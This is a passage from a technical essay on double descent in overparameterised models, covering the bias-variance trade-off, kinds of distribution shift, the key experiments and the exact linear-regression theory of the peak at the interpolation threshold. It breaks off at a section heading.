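# Double descent in overparameterised models, and what it does and does not imply for stability under distribution shift

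## Training error, test error and the kinds of distribution shift

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's error depends on its size. As a model grows towards the point where it can fit its training data exactly, its error on new examples from the same source as that data can climb to a peak. As the model grows further, this error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. But people mostly use models on data from other sources, and it remains an open question how much a very large model's good results on held-out test data tell us about its performance on other kinds of data.

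*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) mentions a sepsis prediction model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, that did substantially worse in practice than its vendor had claimed. It also describes a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and it is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland.

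### Two errors on one distribution

A supervised model learns from $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its label. The usual assumption is that the examples are independent draws from one probability distribution $P$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction: for classification it can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and for regression it is usually the squared difference. The training error of a predictor $h$ is its average loss on the examples it learned from,

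$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i),$$

and its in-distribution (ID) error is its expected loss on a new draw from the same distribution, $R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(h(x), y)]$. Empirical risk minimisation means picking, out of all the functions a model can represent, one with the lowest training error.

Practitioners can't compute the ID error exactly because they don't know $P$, so they estimate it by measuring the error on examples held out of training. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes the difficulty as a mismatch of goals, because the algorithm lowers the training error while its user wants a low ID error.

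### The bias-variance trade-off

If we take ten points along one period of a sine wave, $\sin(2\pi x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, add a little random noise to each, and fit polynomials by least squares, a straight line fits poorly but a cubic follows the wave closely. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, one per point, so it passes through every point but swings far above and below the wave between them. Its training error is zero and its ID error is large. In a well-known textbook version, the cubic's largest coefficient has a magnitude of about 25, while the ninth-degree polynomial's is over a million, and the latter's huge positive and negative terms cancel at the ten points but not between them.

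There is an exact way to account for this. Suppose each label is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true relation and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and imagine repeating the fit on many fresh training sets $S$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, gives the standard decomposition of the expected squared error at an input $x$:

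$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f(x;S))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S \hat f(x;S) - f(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_S\big(\hat f(x;S) - \mathbb{E}_S \hat f(x;S)\big)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

The first term is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the fits from all those training sets. It is large for the straight line, which cannot match a sine wave. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the fit changes when the training set changes. The $\sigma^2$ term is noise that no model can remove.

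Extra coefficients generally lower the bias and raise the variance. For least squares with $p$ coefficients and $n$ points, the variance averaged over the training inputs is $p\sigma^2/n$, a formula that *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) uses to explain the classical curve. With ten points, the cubic has a variance of $0.4\sigma^2$, while the ninth-degree polynomial has the full $\sigma^2$ because it reproduces every noisy label. Because the bias falls and the variance rises as the model grows, the error traces a U, with its lowest point at an intermediate size. Belkin and colleagues quote a standard textbook's warning, drawn from this curve, that a model with no training error has overfitted its training examples and will usually predict poorly on new ones.

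The formula $p\sigma^2/n$ describes the variance at the training inputs only. In a fixed design, the test reuses the training inputs with fresh noise in the labels, while in a random design it draws new inputs too. According to *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024), much of the intuition behind the U came from fixed designs, whereas researchers have shown double descent only in random ones, so the two findings do not contradict each other. The design matters because models that fit the training data exactly all predict the training labels at the training inputs, so further growth can change the error only at other inputs.

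### Past the exact fit

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including those with noisy labels. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which training error first reaches zero, which was ten coefficients in the example above. It depends on the data as well as the model. Belkin and colleagues expect a network with one output to need at least as many parameters as there are training examples, and one with $K$ outputs to need about $K$ times as many. ImageNet has about a million photographs in about a thousand classes, so by this estimate a network would need roughly a billion parameters to interpolate it. A network far past the threshold on a small data set can therefore fall short of it on a large one. An overparameterised model is larger than the threshold, so many settings of its parameters fit the training data exactly.

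Exactly one polynomial of degree at most nine passes through ten points with distinct x-values. With an eleventh coefficient, infinitely many polynomials fit the points exactly. All of them have zero training error, so which one training produces depends on the inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

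The older remedy for overfitting was to rule out complicated solutions by keeping the model small. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues instead for a soft preference for simpler solutions. For example, a high-degree polynomial can be fitted with a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $\gamma > 1$, which penalises the coefficients $w_j$ of higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the result is a straight line, although the model could have represented far more complicated curves. Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial, a plain fifteenth-degree one and a fifteenth-degree one with such a penalty on three regression problems. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two at every training-set size. So a large model need not overfit, provided its inductive bias suits the problem. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) fits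 polynomials up to degree 50 and finds that they can also show the second descent, with the error falling again well past the threshold, as Belkin and colleagues had found in neural networks.

But all of this concerns ID error, which weights each input by how often $P$ produces it. Predictions for inputs that $P$ never produces don't affect ID error, however wrong they are. The cubic from the textbook exercise is roughly $0.31 + 7.99x - 25.43x^2 + 17.37x^3$. At $x = 1$ it gives 0.24, close to the true value of 0. At $x = 1.5$ it gives 13.7, although the true value is still 0. No test set with inputs between 0 and 1 could have revealed that error. Whether ID error limits error under another distribution depends on how the two distributions overlap, which theorems in a later section make precise.

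### Kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) error, written $R_Q(h)$, is the expected loss on data from a distribution $Q$ that differs from the training distribution. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and use. Its example is a spam filter that took years to build, during which the spam changed. The joint distribution is the product $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is the distribution of inputs and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label given the input. Either factor can change.

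In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when the pixels are darker but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a more severe example, in which the training images are photographs of dogs and the test images are drawings of dogs. Cai and colleagues note that giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new data can work when the shift is small, but that new data may be needed when the inputs are of a kind absent from training.

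An old argument that large models should cope well with covariate shift depends on their learning the true relation, not just being able to express it. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues list the effect of model capacity as a recurring theme of their book. A model too simple to express the true relation fits best where the training inputs are dense, and that fit is wrong once the inputs move. A model that has learned the true relation avoids this problem wherever the inputs fall, but a model able to express the relation may still fail to learn it. For example, some ninth-degree polynomial stays within 0.01 of the sine wave everywhere between 0 and 1, yet fitting ten noisy points did not find it.

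Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. Suppose a model predicts from a flat's size and street whether its rent is above £1,500 a month. After some years of rising rents, the correct label for some of the same flats will have changed. A model of any size that reproduces the old relation will now mislabel those flats, and nobody could have detected the change from the old data alone.

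Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, kept these two cases separate. They set aside simultaneous changes in both factors because they considered them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Cai and colleagues hold that real shifts combine the two. Their employment example makes this plausible, since Maryland has a different mix of people from West Virginia, and people of the same description may also have different chances of a job there. Their method splits a model's extra loss into three parts, which come from a larger share of hard but familiar cases, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training. It can compare the relations in the two places only on inputs common to both.

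A third kind of shift is a change in the mix of groups within the data. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) illustrates it with cows, which mostly stand on grass in the training photographs, and camels, which mostly stand on sand. The link between background and animal is a spurious correlation: it holds in most of the training data but fails elsewhere. As a hypothetical example, if 95% of the training photographs follow this pattern, a classifier that looks only at the background has an ID error of 5%. Its error rises to 50% on new photographs in which half the cows are on sand and half the camels are on grass. Its worst-group error, the highest error among the predefined groups, is 100% in both cases because it gets every cow on sand wrong. A classifier that looks at the animal and errs 6% of the time on every background would still have a higher ID error.

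Zhao describes the same situation with a toy model. A core feature always determines the label, and a spurious feature agrees with the label with probability $p_e$, which varies between environments. If $p_e$ is the same in all the training data, one cannot tell from that data which feature is unstable.

Small worst-case input changes are a different sort of test. Someone takes a photograph of a stop sign and alters each pixel by too little for the eye to notice, choosing the alterations so that the classifier reads a different sign. The quantity of interest is

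$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(h(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

the expected loss when an adversary picks the worst change $\delta$ within a budget $\varepsilon$. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, included tests of this kind with budgets as small as half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. In the other shifts $Q$ is fixed before anyone looks at the model. Here the change depends on the model under attack, so two models face different test data.

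These names are not used consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some require $P(y \mid x)$ to stay the same while another requires it to change. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) instead sorts shifts by cause, into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift (a change in how common each class is). Zhao advises checking whether the part that a definition holds fixed is actually fixed in the case at hand, since any guarantee depends on that assumption.

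### Two senses of stability

A claim that a model is "stable" under a shift can mean that its OOD error is low. It can also mean that its robustness gap is small, the gap being OOD error minus ID error for the same model. (Learning theorists also call an algorithm stable if replacing one training example barely changes its result, which is a separate property.) The two quantities are linked by

$$R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + \big(R_Q(h) - R_P(h)\big),$$

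where the bracket is the gap, or what Zhao calls the price of changing distributions.

Suppose model A has an ID error of 10% and an OOD error of 14%, and model B has 4% and 10%. B's error on the shifted data is four points lower, but its gap between ID and OOD error is larger, at six points against four. Researchers do use "robust" to mean having a smaller gap. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%, and call the first more robust although it is slightly worse on the shifted data.

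B is the better choice for the shifted data. The gap is useful for judging how far to trust an ordinary test result, and B's is the more misleading of the two because its error is 4% on the test set and 10% in use. The gap is a poor target on its own, since a classifier that always gives the same label has no gap as long as the classes stay equally common. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) also warns that closing the gap can lower accuracy on both kinds of data. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) reports both the gap and OOD accuracy, because OOD accuracy alone does not show how much a model has lost.

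The distinction between OOD error and the robustness gap matters for double descent in particular. Suppose A and B are the same kind of network, but B is larger and further past the interpolation threshold, and its extra parameters cut ID error by six points and OOD error by four. B is better than A on both kinds of data, but its robustness gap is two points wider. The gap widens whenever OOD error falls by less than ID error.

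## The double-descent curve and the experiments behind it

Belkin and colleagues named double descent in a paper posted in 2018 and published in 2019. They fitted models of increasing size to the same training set, going well past the interpolation threshold, where training error reaches zero, and plotted training and test error against the number of parameters. For random-feature models, a small neural network and ensembles of decision trees, test error fell, rose to a peak near the threshold, and then fell again.

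### Random features, a small network and forests

A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and stays fixed, so training sets only the output weights. The main version in the 2018 experiments was

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, e^{i\langle v_k, x\rangle},$$

where $x$ is an image written as a list of pixel values, each $v_k$ is a random vector chosen before training, and only the coefficients $a_k$ depend on the data. Each term, known as a random Fourier feature, is a wave with a random direction and frequency. Belkin and colleagues set the coefficients by least squares. With more features than examples, where the exact fit is no longer unique, they took the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit whose coefficient vector has the smallest length.

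They trained on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. As the number of features grew, the test error traced the textbook U and then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. The model has a separate set of coefficients for each of the ten digits, so at the peak it has 100,000 coefficients, one for each pairing of an example with a class. With more features, the error fell steeply to below the lowest point of the U. The best model was the limit of infinitely many features, a kernel machine that can be computed directly without choosing random features. The curve had the same shape on samples of photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts.

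The norm of the coefficient vector also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell. To show how this affects the fitted function, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with one-dimensional inputs, using features that are flat on one side of a random point and linear on the other. Both 40 and 4,000 features are enough to pass through all ten points. The norm, scaled for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features looks much smoother. They explain the second descent by arguing that a larger family contains more exact fits, so the smallest norm among them is lower, and that smooth functions suit most real data. The next section derives why the norm becomes so large at the threshold.

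Belkin and colleagues also trained a neural network with one hidden layer, and they trained all of its weights, which they had not done with the random-feature models. With 784 pixels, ten classes and $H$ hidden units, the network has $795H + 10$ parameters. On 4,000 digits the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, which matches their rule of multiplying examples by classes. For ImageNet the rule gives a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks at the time had fewer, and Belkin and colleagues thought the classical U-shaped curve described those networks better.

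The network experiment is complicated by a change in the training procedure at the threshold, where the error peaked. Small networks are hard to train well because stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps computed from a few examples at a time, often settles on a poor fit. So the researchers started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, and each network above it from random weights. They also ran the MNIST experiment with random starting weights throughout. The results varied more and the training error no longer fell steadily with size, but the double descent was still visible.

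The last family was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree sorts inputs through a series of questions and gives one prediction at each end point, or leaf. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the 10,000 training digits, then averaged increasing numbers of fully grown trees. The test error rose as the single tree approached an exact fit and fell as they averaged more trees. They got a similar curve from boosting, which adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

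### Earlier sightings

Belkin and colleagues offered reasons why researchers might have overlooked the peak. Classical statistics mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features. Regularisation, such as penalising large coefficients, flattens or removes the peak. People who train neural networks usually end training once the error on held-out data stops falling, which has a similar effect. The peak is also narrow enough to miss.

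Some researchers had seen double descent long before the 2019 paper. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a 2020 letter to the journal that had published that paper, Loog, Viering and colleagues traced it back to 1989. That year Vallet and colleagues trained minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data and found double descent while varying the number of examples instead of the number of features. Double descent depends on the ratio of the two, and Opper and colleagues showed in 1990 that in certain settings the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as this ratio moves away from one. In 2000 Duin published curves for real data, plotted against the number of features, that look much like those of 2018. Skurichina and Duin had already found that adding random features could improve a classifier at the peak.

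In Duin's early experiments, a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, showed no such peak. Loog and colleagues take this as a sign that some loss functions may not produce double descent at all. They also acknowledge that the 2018 experiments went well beyond the earlier ones by finding double descent in neural networks and decision forests.

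Engineers had seen the same spike without treating it as a phenomenon of its own. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed maps of sea-surface temperature from a small number of sensors, describing each map as a mixture of 100 standard patterns. Without regularisation, the error could spike when the number of sensors was close to 100, provided the reconstruction had something to amplify, such as measurement noise or detail that the 100 patterns leave out. The documentation of a popular software package for placing sensors already showed such a spike. Engineers in the field commonly use exactly as many sensors as patterns, which Klishin and colleagues identify as the worst possible choice. Regularisation removed the spike in every case they tried.

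### Deep networks, training time and sample size

The 2018 experiments used shallow models and small data sets. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the curve in architectures then in use, including ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image classifier), a plainer five-layer convolutional network, and transformers that translate between languages. They varied the width of each. In one experiment they used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave 15% of the images a wrong label, and trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. As the width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which the network could just fit its training set, and fell again up to the standard width, the largest in that experiment.

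The peak moved when they changed the training and left the network alone, so parameter count could not be what fixed its position. They proposed a different measure, the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ on a distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\{\, n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))] \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most $\varepsilon$, which the paper sets to 0.1. Longer training raises this number. Wrong labels and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images) make the data harder to fit, so it takes a larger network to reach that error on the training set, and in the experiments the peak in test error moved to larger networks.

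They hypothesised that raising this complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise or lower it when the two are about equal. They called the hypothesis informal because they could not say how far "well below" and "well above" are, or how wide the interval between them is. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a rise in error anywhere near the threshold is compatible with it unless one fixes the interval beforehand.

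If longer training raises effective complexity, a single large network should pass through the interpolation threshold during training. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, a large ResNet's test error did fall, rise and fall again as training continued. The test error of a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data followed a U-shaped curve, so it did best when training stopped early, while a small network's error kept falling.

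Adding data also moves the threshold, since fitting more examples takes a larger model. In a German-to-English translation task, Nakkiran and colleagues found that some transformers did worse on test data when trained on 18,000 samples than on 4,000. The larger sample lowered the test-error curve as a whole but shifted its peak towards larger models, and the transformers that did worse were at the new peak.

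Label noise strongly affected these results. Without added noise, test error for ResNets on CIFAR-10 plateaued near the threshold, and adding wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, test error peaked even with the original labels. The second descent over training time was more fragile and appeared only in settings with added noise.

Nakkiran and colleagues did not think that random label errors were essential to double descent. They suggested replacing the errors with a deterministic rule too intricate for the network to learn, and expected the same curve even though the labels would contain no randomness. On this view, wrong labels are one way of making the data hard for the model to express, and a hard data set such as CIFAR-100 may be another. Stopping training at the best moment removed the peak in most cases, though it persisted for ResNets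 on CIFAR-100.

### The test data

All of these curves plot in-distribution (ID) error. Belkin and colleagues tested on held-out examples from the data sets they had trained on, and so did Nakkiran and colleagues, except in one experiment with adversarially altered images. That experiment belongs with the later discussion of worst-case changes.

There is a technical wrinkle, since Nakkiran and colleagues often trained on partly wrong labels and tested on correct ones. It hardly matters here. Suppose a fraction $p$ of labels in a $K$-class problem is replaced at random with one of the other classes. A classifier with error $e$ on correct labels then has error

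$$p + e\left(1 - \frac{pK}{K-1}\right)$$

on new examples with the same label noise. For ten classes and 15% noise this is $0.15 + 0.83e$, so an error of 10% becomes about 23%. One curve is a straight-line rescaling of the other, and the peak stays where it was.

The one theorem in Belkin and colleagues' paper is likewise about familiar inputs. It assumes noiseless labels from a true function $h^*$ and training inputs spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube. With high probability, any interpolator $h$ from the family of the kernel machine then satisfies

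$$\sup_{x}|h(x)-h^*(x)| < A e^{-B(n/\log n)^{1/d}}\big(\|h^*\|+\|h\|\big)$$

for constants $A$ and $B$, where the supremum runs over the cube. The bound is smallest for the interpolator of smallest norm, which is the theorem's argument for preferring it. In high dimensions more data barely tighten the bound: with 784 pixels and 10,000 examples, $(n/\log n)^{1/d}$ is about 1.009, and with a million examples it is about 1.014. Outside the cube the theorem gives no bound at all.

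### Later work on training time and on diffusion models

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, re-examined the second descent over training time and measured the loss separately on correctly and wrongly labelled images. They trained fully connected networks of three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. For about 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only the correct labels. It then began to fit the wrong ones, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again.

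The two smaller networks never showed a second descent, although by the end they fitted the wrong labels about as well as the largest did. So fitting the noise is not enough to bring the test loss down again. Kubo and colleagues also found that the seven-layer network's deeper layers came to process correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class differently, which may be how it fits the wrong labels without harming its other predictions. But the five-layer network separated them about as well, so this separation cannot be the whole explanation for the second descent. Because the three networks differ in both depth and parameter count, the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

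In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the second descent occurs but is incomplete. One might expect the usual curve, because training is a regression with squared loss in which a network learns to predict random noise added to real images. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) derives the curve exactly for a random-feature model and then checks it on larger networks.

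Suppose there are $n$ training images, each with $m$ draws of noise. The random-feature model has to fit $nm$ noisy images, and its error peaks at about $nm$ hidden units. But the test loss starts to rise much earlier, at about $n$ hidden units, regardless of $m$. Past the peak, the loss falls again. With two or more draws per image, it levels off above its first minimum, but with one draw the problem is an ordinary regression and the loss ends below that minimum.

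A bias-variance decomposition shows that the problem is the bias, which keeps growing past the peak, while the variance falls as it does in ordinary regression. The noisy copies of each training image form a cluster around it, and the function that best removes noise from all the clusters leads back to the training images. A larger network comes closer to this function, so it reproduces its training set instead of learning what images in general look like. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting, in contrast to benign overfitting, in which a model interpolates noisy labels but its excess ID error still tends to zero.

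The same peak and high plateau appeared in U-Nets, a standard architecture for image generation, trained on small greyscale photographs of faces. The U-Nets ranged from about 29,000 to 240 million parameters. In practice, each training image appears with thousands of noise draws, which pushes the peak to enormous model sizes, so practitioners are likely to see only the rising part of the curve. With early stopping, the test loss fell steadily as the networks grew, and large networks stopped at the right time did better than small ones trained to the end. However, a separate measure of image quality still showed double descent under early stopping. All the U-Net results come from one data set.

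### What counts as a larger model

The shape of a curve of error against model size depends on how size is measured. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar re-ran the 2018 forest, boosting and random-feature experiments and argued that the horizontal axis in each combines two different ways of adding parameters.

This is easiest to see in the forests, where the rising part of the curve comes from adding leaves to one tree and the falling part comes from averaging more trees. With the number of trees fixed, the error followed a U-shaped curve or levelled off as the number of leaves increased. Adding trees with the number of leaves fixed made the error fall and then level off. The peak appears where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move it or make it disappear by switching earlier.

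Adding features to a random-features model can change both the number of directions fitted and the quality of those directions. "A U-turn on Double Descent" proves that when there are more features than examples, the minimum-norm fit is the same as an ordinary least-squares fit on just $n$ new features, where $n$ is the number of examples. Each new feature is a combination of the originals and can be computed without the labels. Past the threshold, then, the number of fitted directions stays at $n$, and extra features only improve the directions. When the paper's experiments varied the two separately, test error traced a U-shaped curve as the number of fitted directions grew, and fell steadily as the number of surplus features grew. Alternating between the two kinds of increase produced several peaks, including in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

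They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. All of these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. For a set $I$ of inputs they defined the effective number of parameters as

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}\|s(x)\|^2 .$$

A method that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training examples gives each a weight of $1/k$, so its effective number of parameters is $n/k$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, copying the single nearest label counts as 10,000 parameters and averaging the nearest hundred counts as 100. In all three experiments, the effective number of parameters measured on test inputs fell along the second descent. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against it, the double-descent curve became U-shaped.

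Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, tested the argument on a practical problem, predicting from 500 tuberculosis genomes whether the bacteria resist the drug isoniazid. Adding first leaves and then trees made the squared error fall to about 0.115, rise to a peak of up to 0.145 and end near 0.10. The double descent disappeared when only the leaves or only the trees varied. A single tree had an error of 0.137 with two leaves, 0.107 with twenty and 0.194 at the largest setting, while going from one tree to fifty, at up to 100 leaves each, lowered the error from 0.136 to 0.097. The shapes of these curves are more trustworthy than the exact errors, because the test set had only 150 genomes and the reported error for a single tree at the largest setting is 0.194 in one experiment and 0.145 in another.

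The effective count has its own weakness, because it is tied to test error. If the labels contain independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a prediction with fixed weights has variance $\sigma^2\|s(x)\|^2$. The count measured on test inputs is therefore proportional to one component of the test error, so we should expect error to rise with it. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that such counts are more or less defined through the error they are supposed to explain. Their alternative measures how differently a model represents different inputs and does not use test error. It increases with the number of trees in a forest, so by this measure the model does become more complex during the second descent.

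Another candidate measure is effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the training data determine. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) computed it from training data alone and found that it tracked test performance closely among linear and deep models with almost no training loss. Curth and colleagues reply that in linear regression it does not fall past the threshold, so it cannot explain the second descent there. Nobody has yet found a measure that everyone accepts.

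The objection is most convincing for forests and boosting, where the peak results from the order in which the experimenter adds parameters. In a random-feature model, the peak does not depend on such a choice. It appears at $n$ features when one keeps adding features and takes the minimum-norm fit. Nakkiran and colleagues also found a peak when they changed only the width of their networks. Curth and colleagues left the question of deep networks open in 2023, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended their count to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks do not necessarily learn functions that are more complex on unseen examples.

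Recounting a model's complexity in these ways does not change the measured errors. A random-feature model well past the threshold predicts new digits far better than one at the threshold, whichever is called more complex. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that practitioners seldom see the peak in test error because common training practices such as early stopping suppress it. It also points out that the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size.

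## Why test error peaks at the interpolation threshold and then falls

For linear regression, we can calculate the double-descent curve exactly and see where the peak comes from. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of $p$ input features plus noise, $y = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ holds the true coefficients and the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The $n$ training inputs are the rows of an $n \times p$ data matrix $X$, and $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of their labels. The excess error of an estimate $\hat\beta$ is its ID squared error minus the $\sigma^2$ that no model can remove. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the excess error is $\|\hat\beta - \beta\|^2$, the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

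### Directions in which the data barely vary

With fewer features than examples, least squares has a single solution, $\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{y}$. Its response to noise is easiest to see from the singular value decomposition, $X = \sum_i d_i u_i v_i^\top$. The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the space of coefficients, and the singular value $d_i$ measures how much the training inputs vary along $v_i$. Substituting this into the solution gives

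$$\hat\beta = \beta + \sum_i \frac{u_i^\top \boldsymbol\varepsilon}{d_i}\, v_i ,$$

where $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ is the list of label errors. Each $u_i^\top\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, so the coefficient error along $v_i$ has variance $\sigma^2/d_i^2$. When $d_i$ is close to zero, a little label noise causes a huge coefficient error, much as a line drawn through two points that almost coincide can have nearly any slope.

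Near-zero singular values appear when $p$ is close to $n$. In a large matrix of independent entries with variance 1, the smallest non-zero squared singular value is close to $(\sqrt n - \sqrt p)^2$. With 100 examples, this is about 8.6 for 50 features, 0.26 for 90, 0.24 for 110 and 17 for 200. In the worst direction, the fit multiplies the noise variance by the reciprocal of this value, which is about 0.12 with 50 features, 4 with 90 or 110, and 0.06 with 200.

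*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) gives an exact account of the peak for normally distributed inputs. Suppose there are $n$ training examples and $p \ge n$ features. The part of one training input that is not a linear combination of the other $n-1$ has a squared length equal to a sum of $p-n+1$ squared standard normal variables. At $p=n$ there is only one such variable, which is often close to zero, and fitting the data exactly requires dividing by it. The average of the reciprocal is infinite when $p$ is $n$ or $n+1$, and is $1/(p-n-1)$ when $p \ge n+2$, so it falls as features are added. The expected test error is infinite for every $p$ from $n-1$ to $n+1$.

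### The minimum-norm interpolator

With more features than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest of the exact fits, is

$$\hat\beta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{y} .$$

Bias is one of two sources of error in the minimum-norm estimate. The estimate is a combination of the $n$ training inputs, so it misses any part of the true coefficient vector $\beta$ that lies outside the directions they span. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, those directions capture on average $n/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$, so the bias grows with $p$.

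The second source is the earlier noise term, which is divided by $d_i$ and shrinks as $p$ grows. Each new feature adds a column to $X$, which lengthens the training input vectors and makes them easier to tell apart, so the non-zero singular values move away from zero. The model can then fit each noisy label with small changes to many coefficients instead of large changes to a few. The division by $d_i$ also explains why the coefficient norm peaked at the threshold in the 2018 random-feature experiments.

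Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the limit in which $n$ and $p$ both grow with a fixed ratio $g = p/n$. ("Ridgeless" means without a penalty on the coefficients.) For uncorrelated features of equal variance and a true coefficient vector of squared length $r^2$, the excess error tends to

$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{\sigma^2 g}{1-g} & \text{for } g<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1g\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{g-1} & \text{for } g>1. \end{cases}$$

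The values below are for $r^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The last column is for ridge regression, which comes up further on.

| $g$ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Squared length of $\hat\beta$ | Excess error, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
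| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

The fixed-design formula $p\sigma^2/n$ gives a variance of 0.225 at $g = 0.9$, a tenth of the value here. The value here is larger because the test inputs are new and vary along directions in which the training inputs happened to barely vary.

In this example, the excess error past the threshold falls to a minimum of 0.75 at $g=2$, then rises towards 1, the excess error from always predicting zero. Any model with $g$ below 0.75 does better than that minimum. Hastie and colleagues show that the best model is below the threshold at any noise level, as long as the features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and include everything that affects the outcome.

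The comparison is slightly odd because $r^2$ stays the same as $p$ changes, so a small $p$ means a smaller true problem as well as a smaller model. The formula can also be used to hold the problem fixed and vary the number of examples. With 200 features, the excess error is 0.75 with 100 examples, 2.59 with about 182, and 0.25 with 400. Nearly doubling the data from 100 examples therefore more than triples the excess error. More data also raised the error of some of Nakkiran and colleagues' translation models.

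### When the larger model wins

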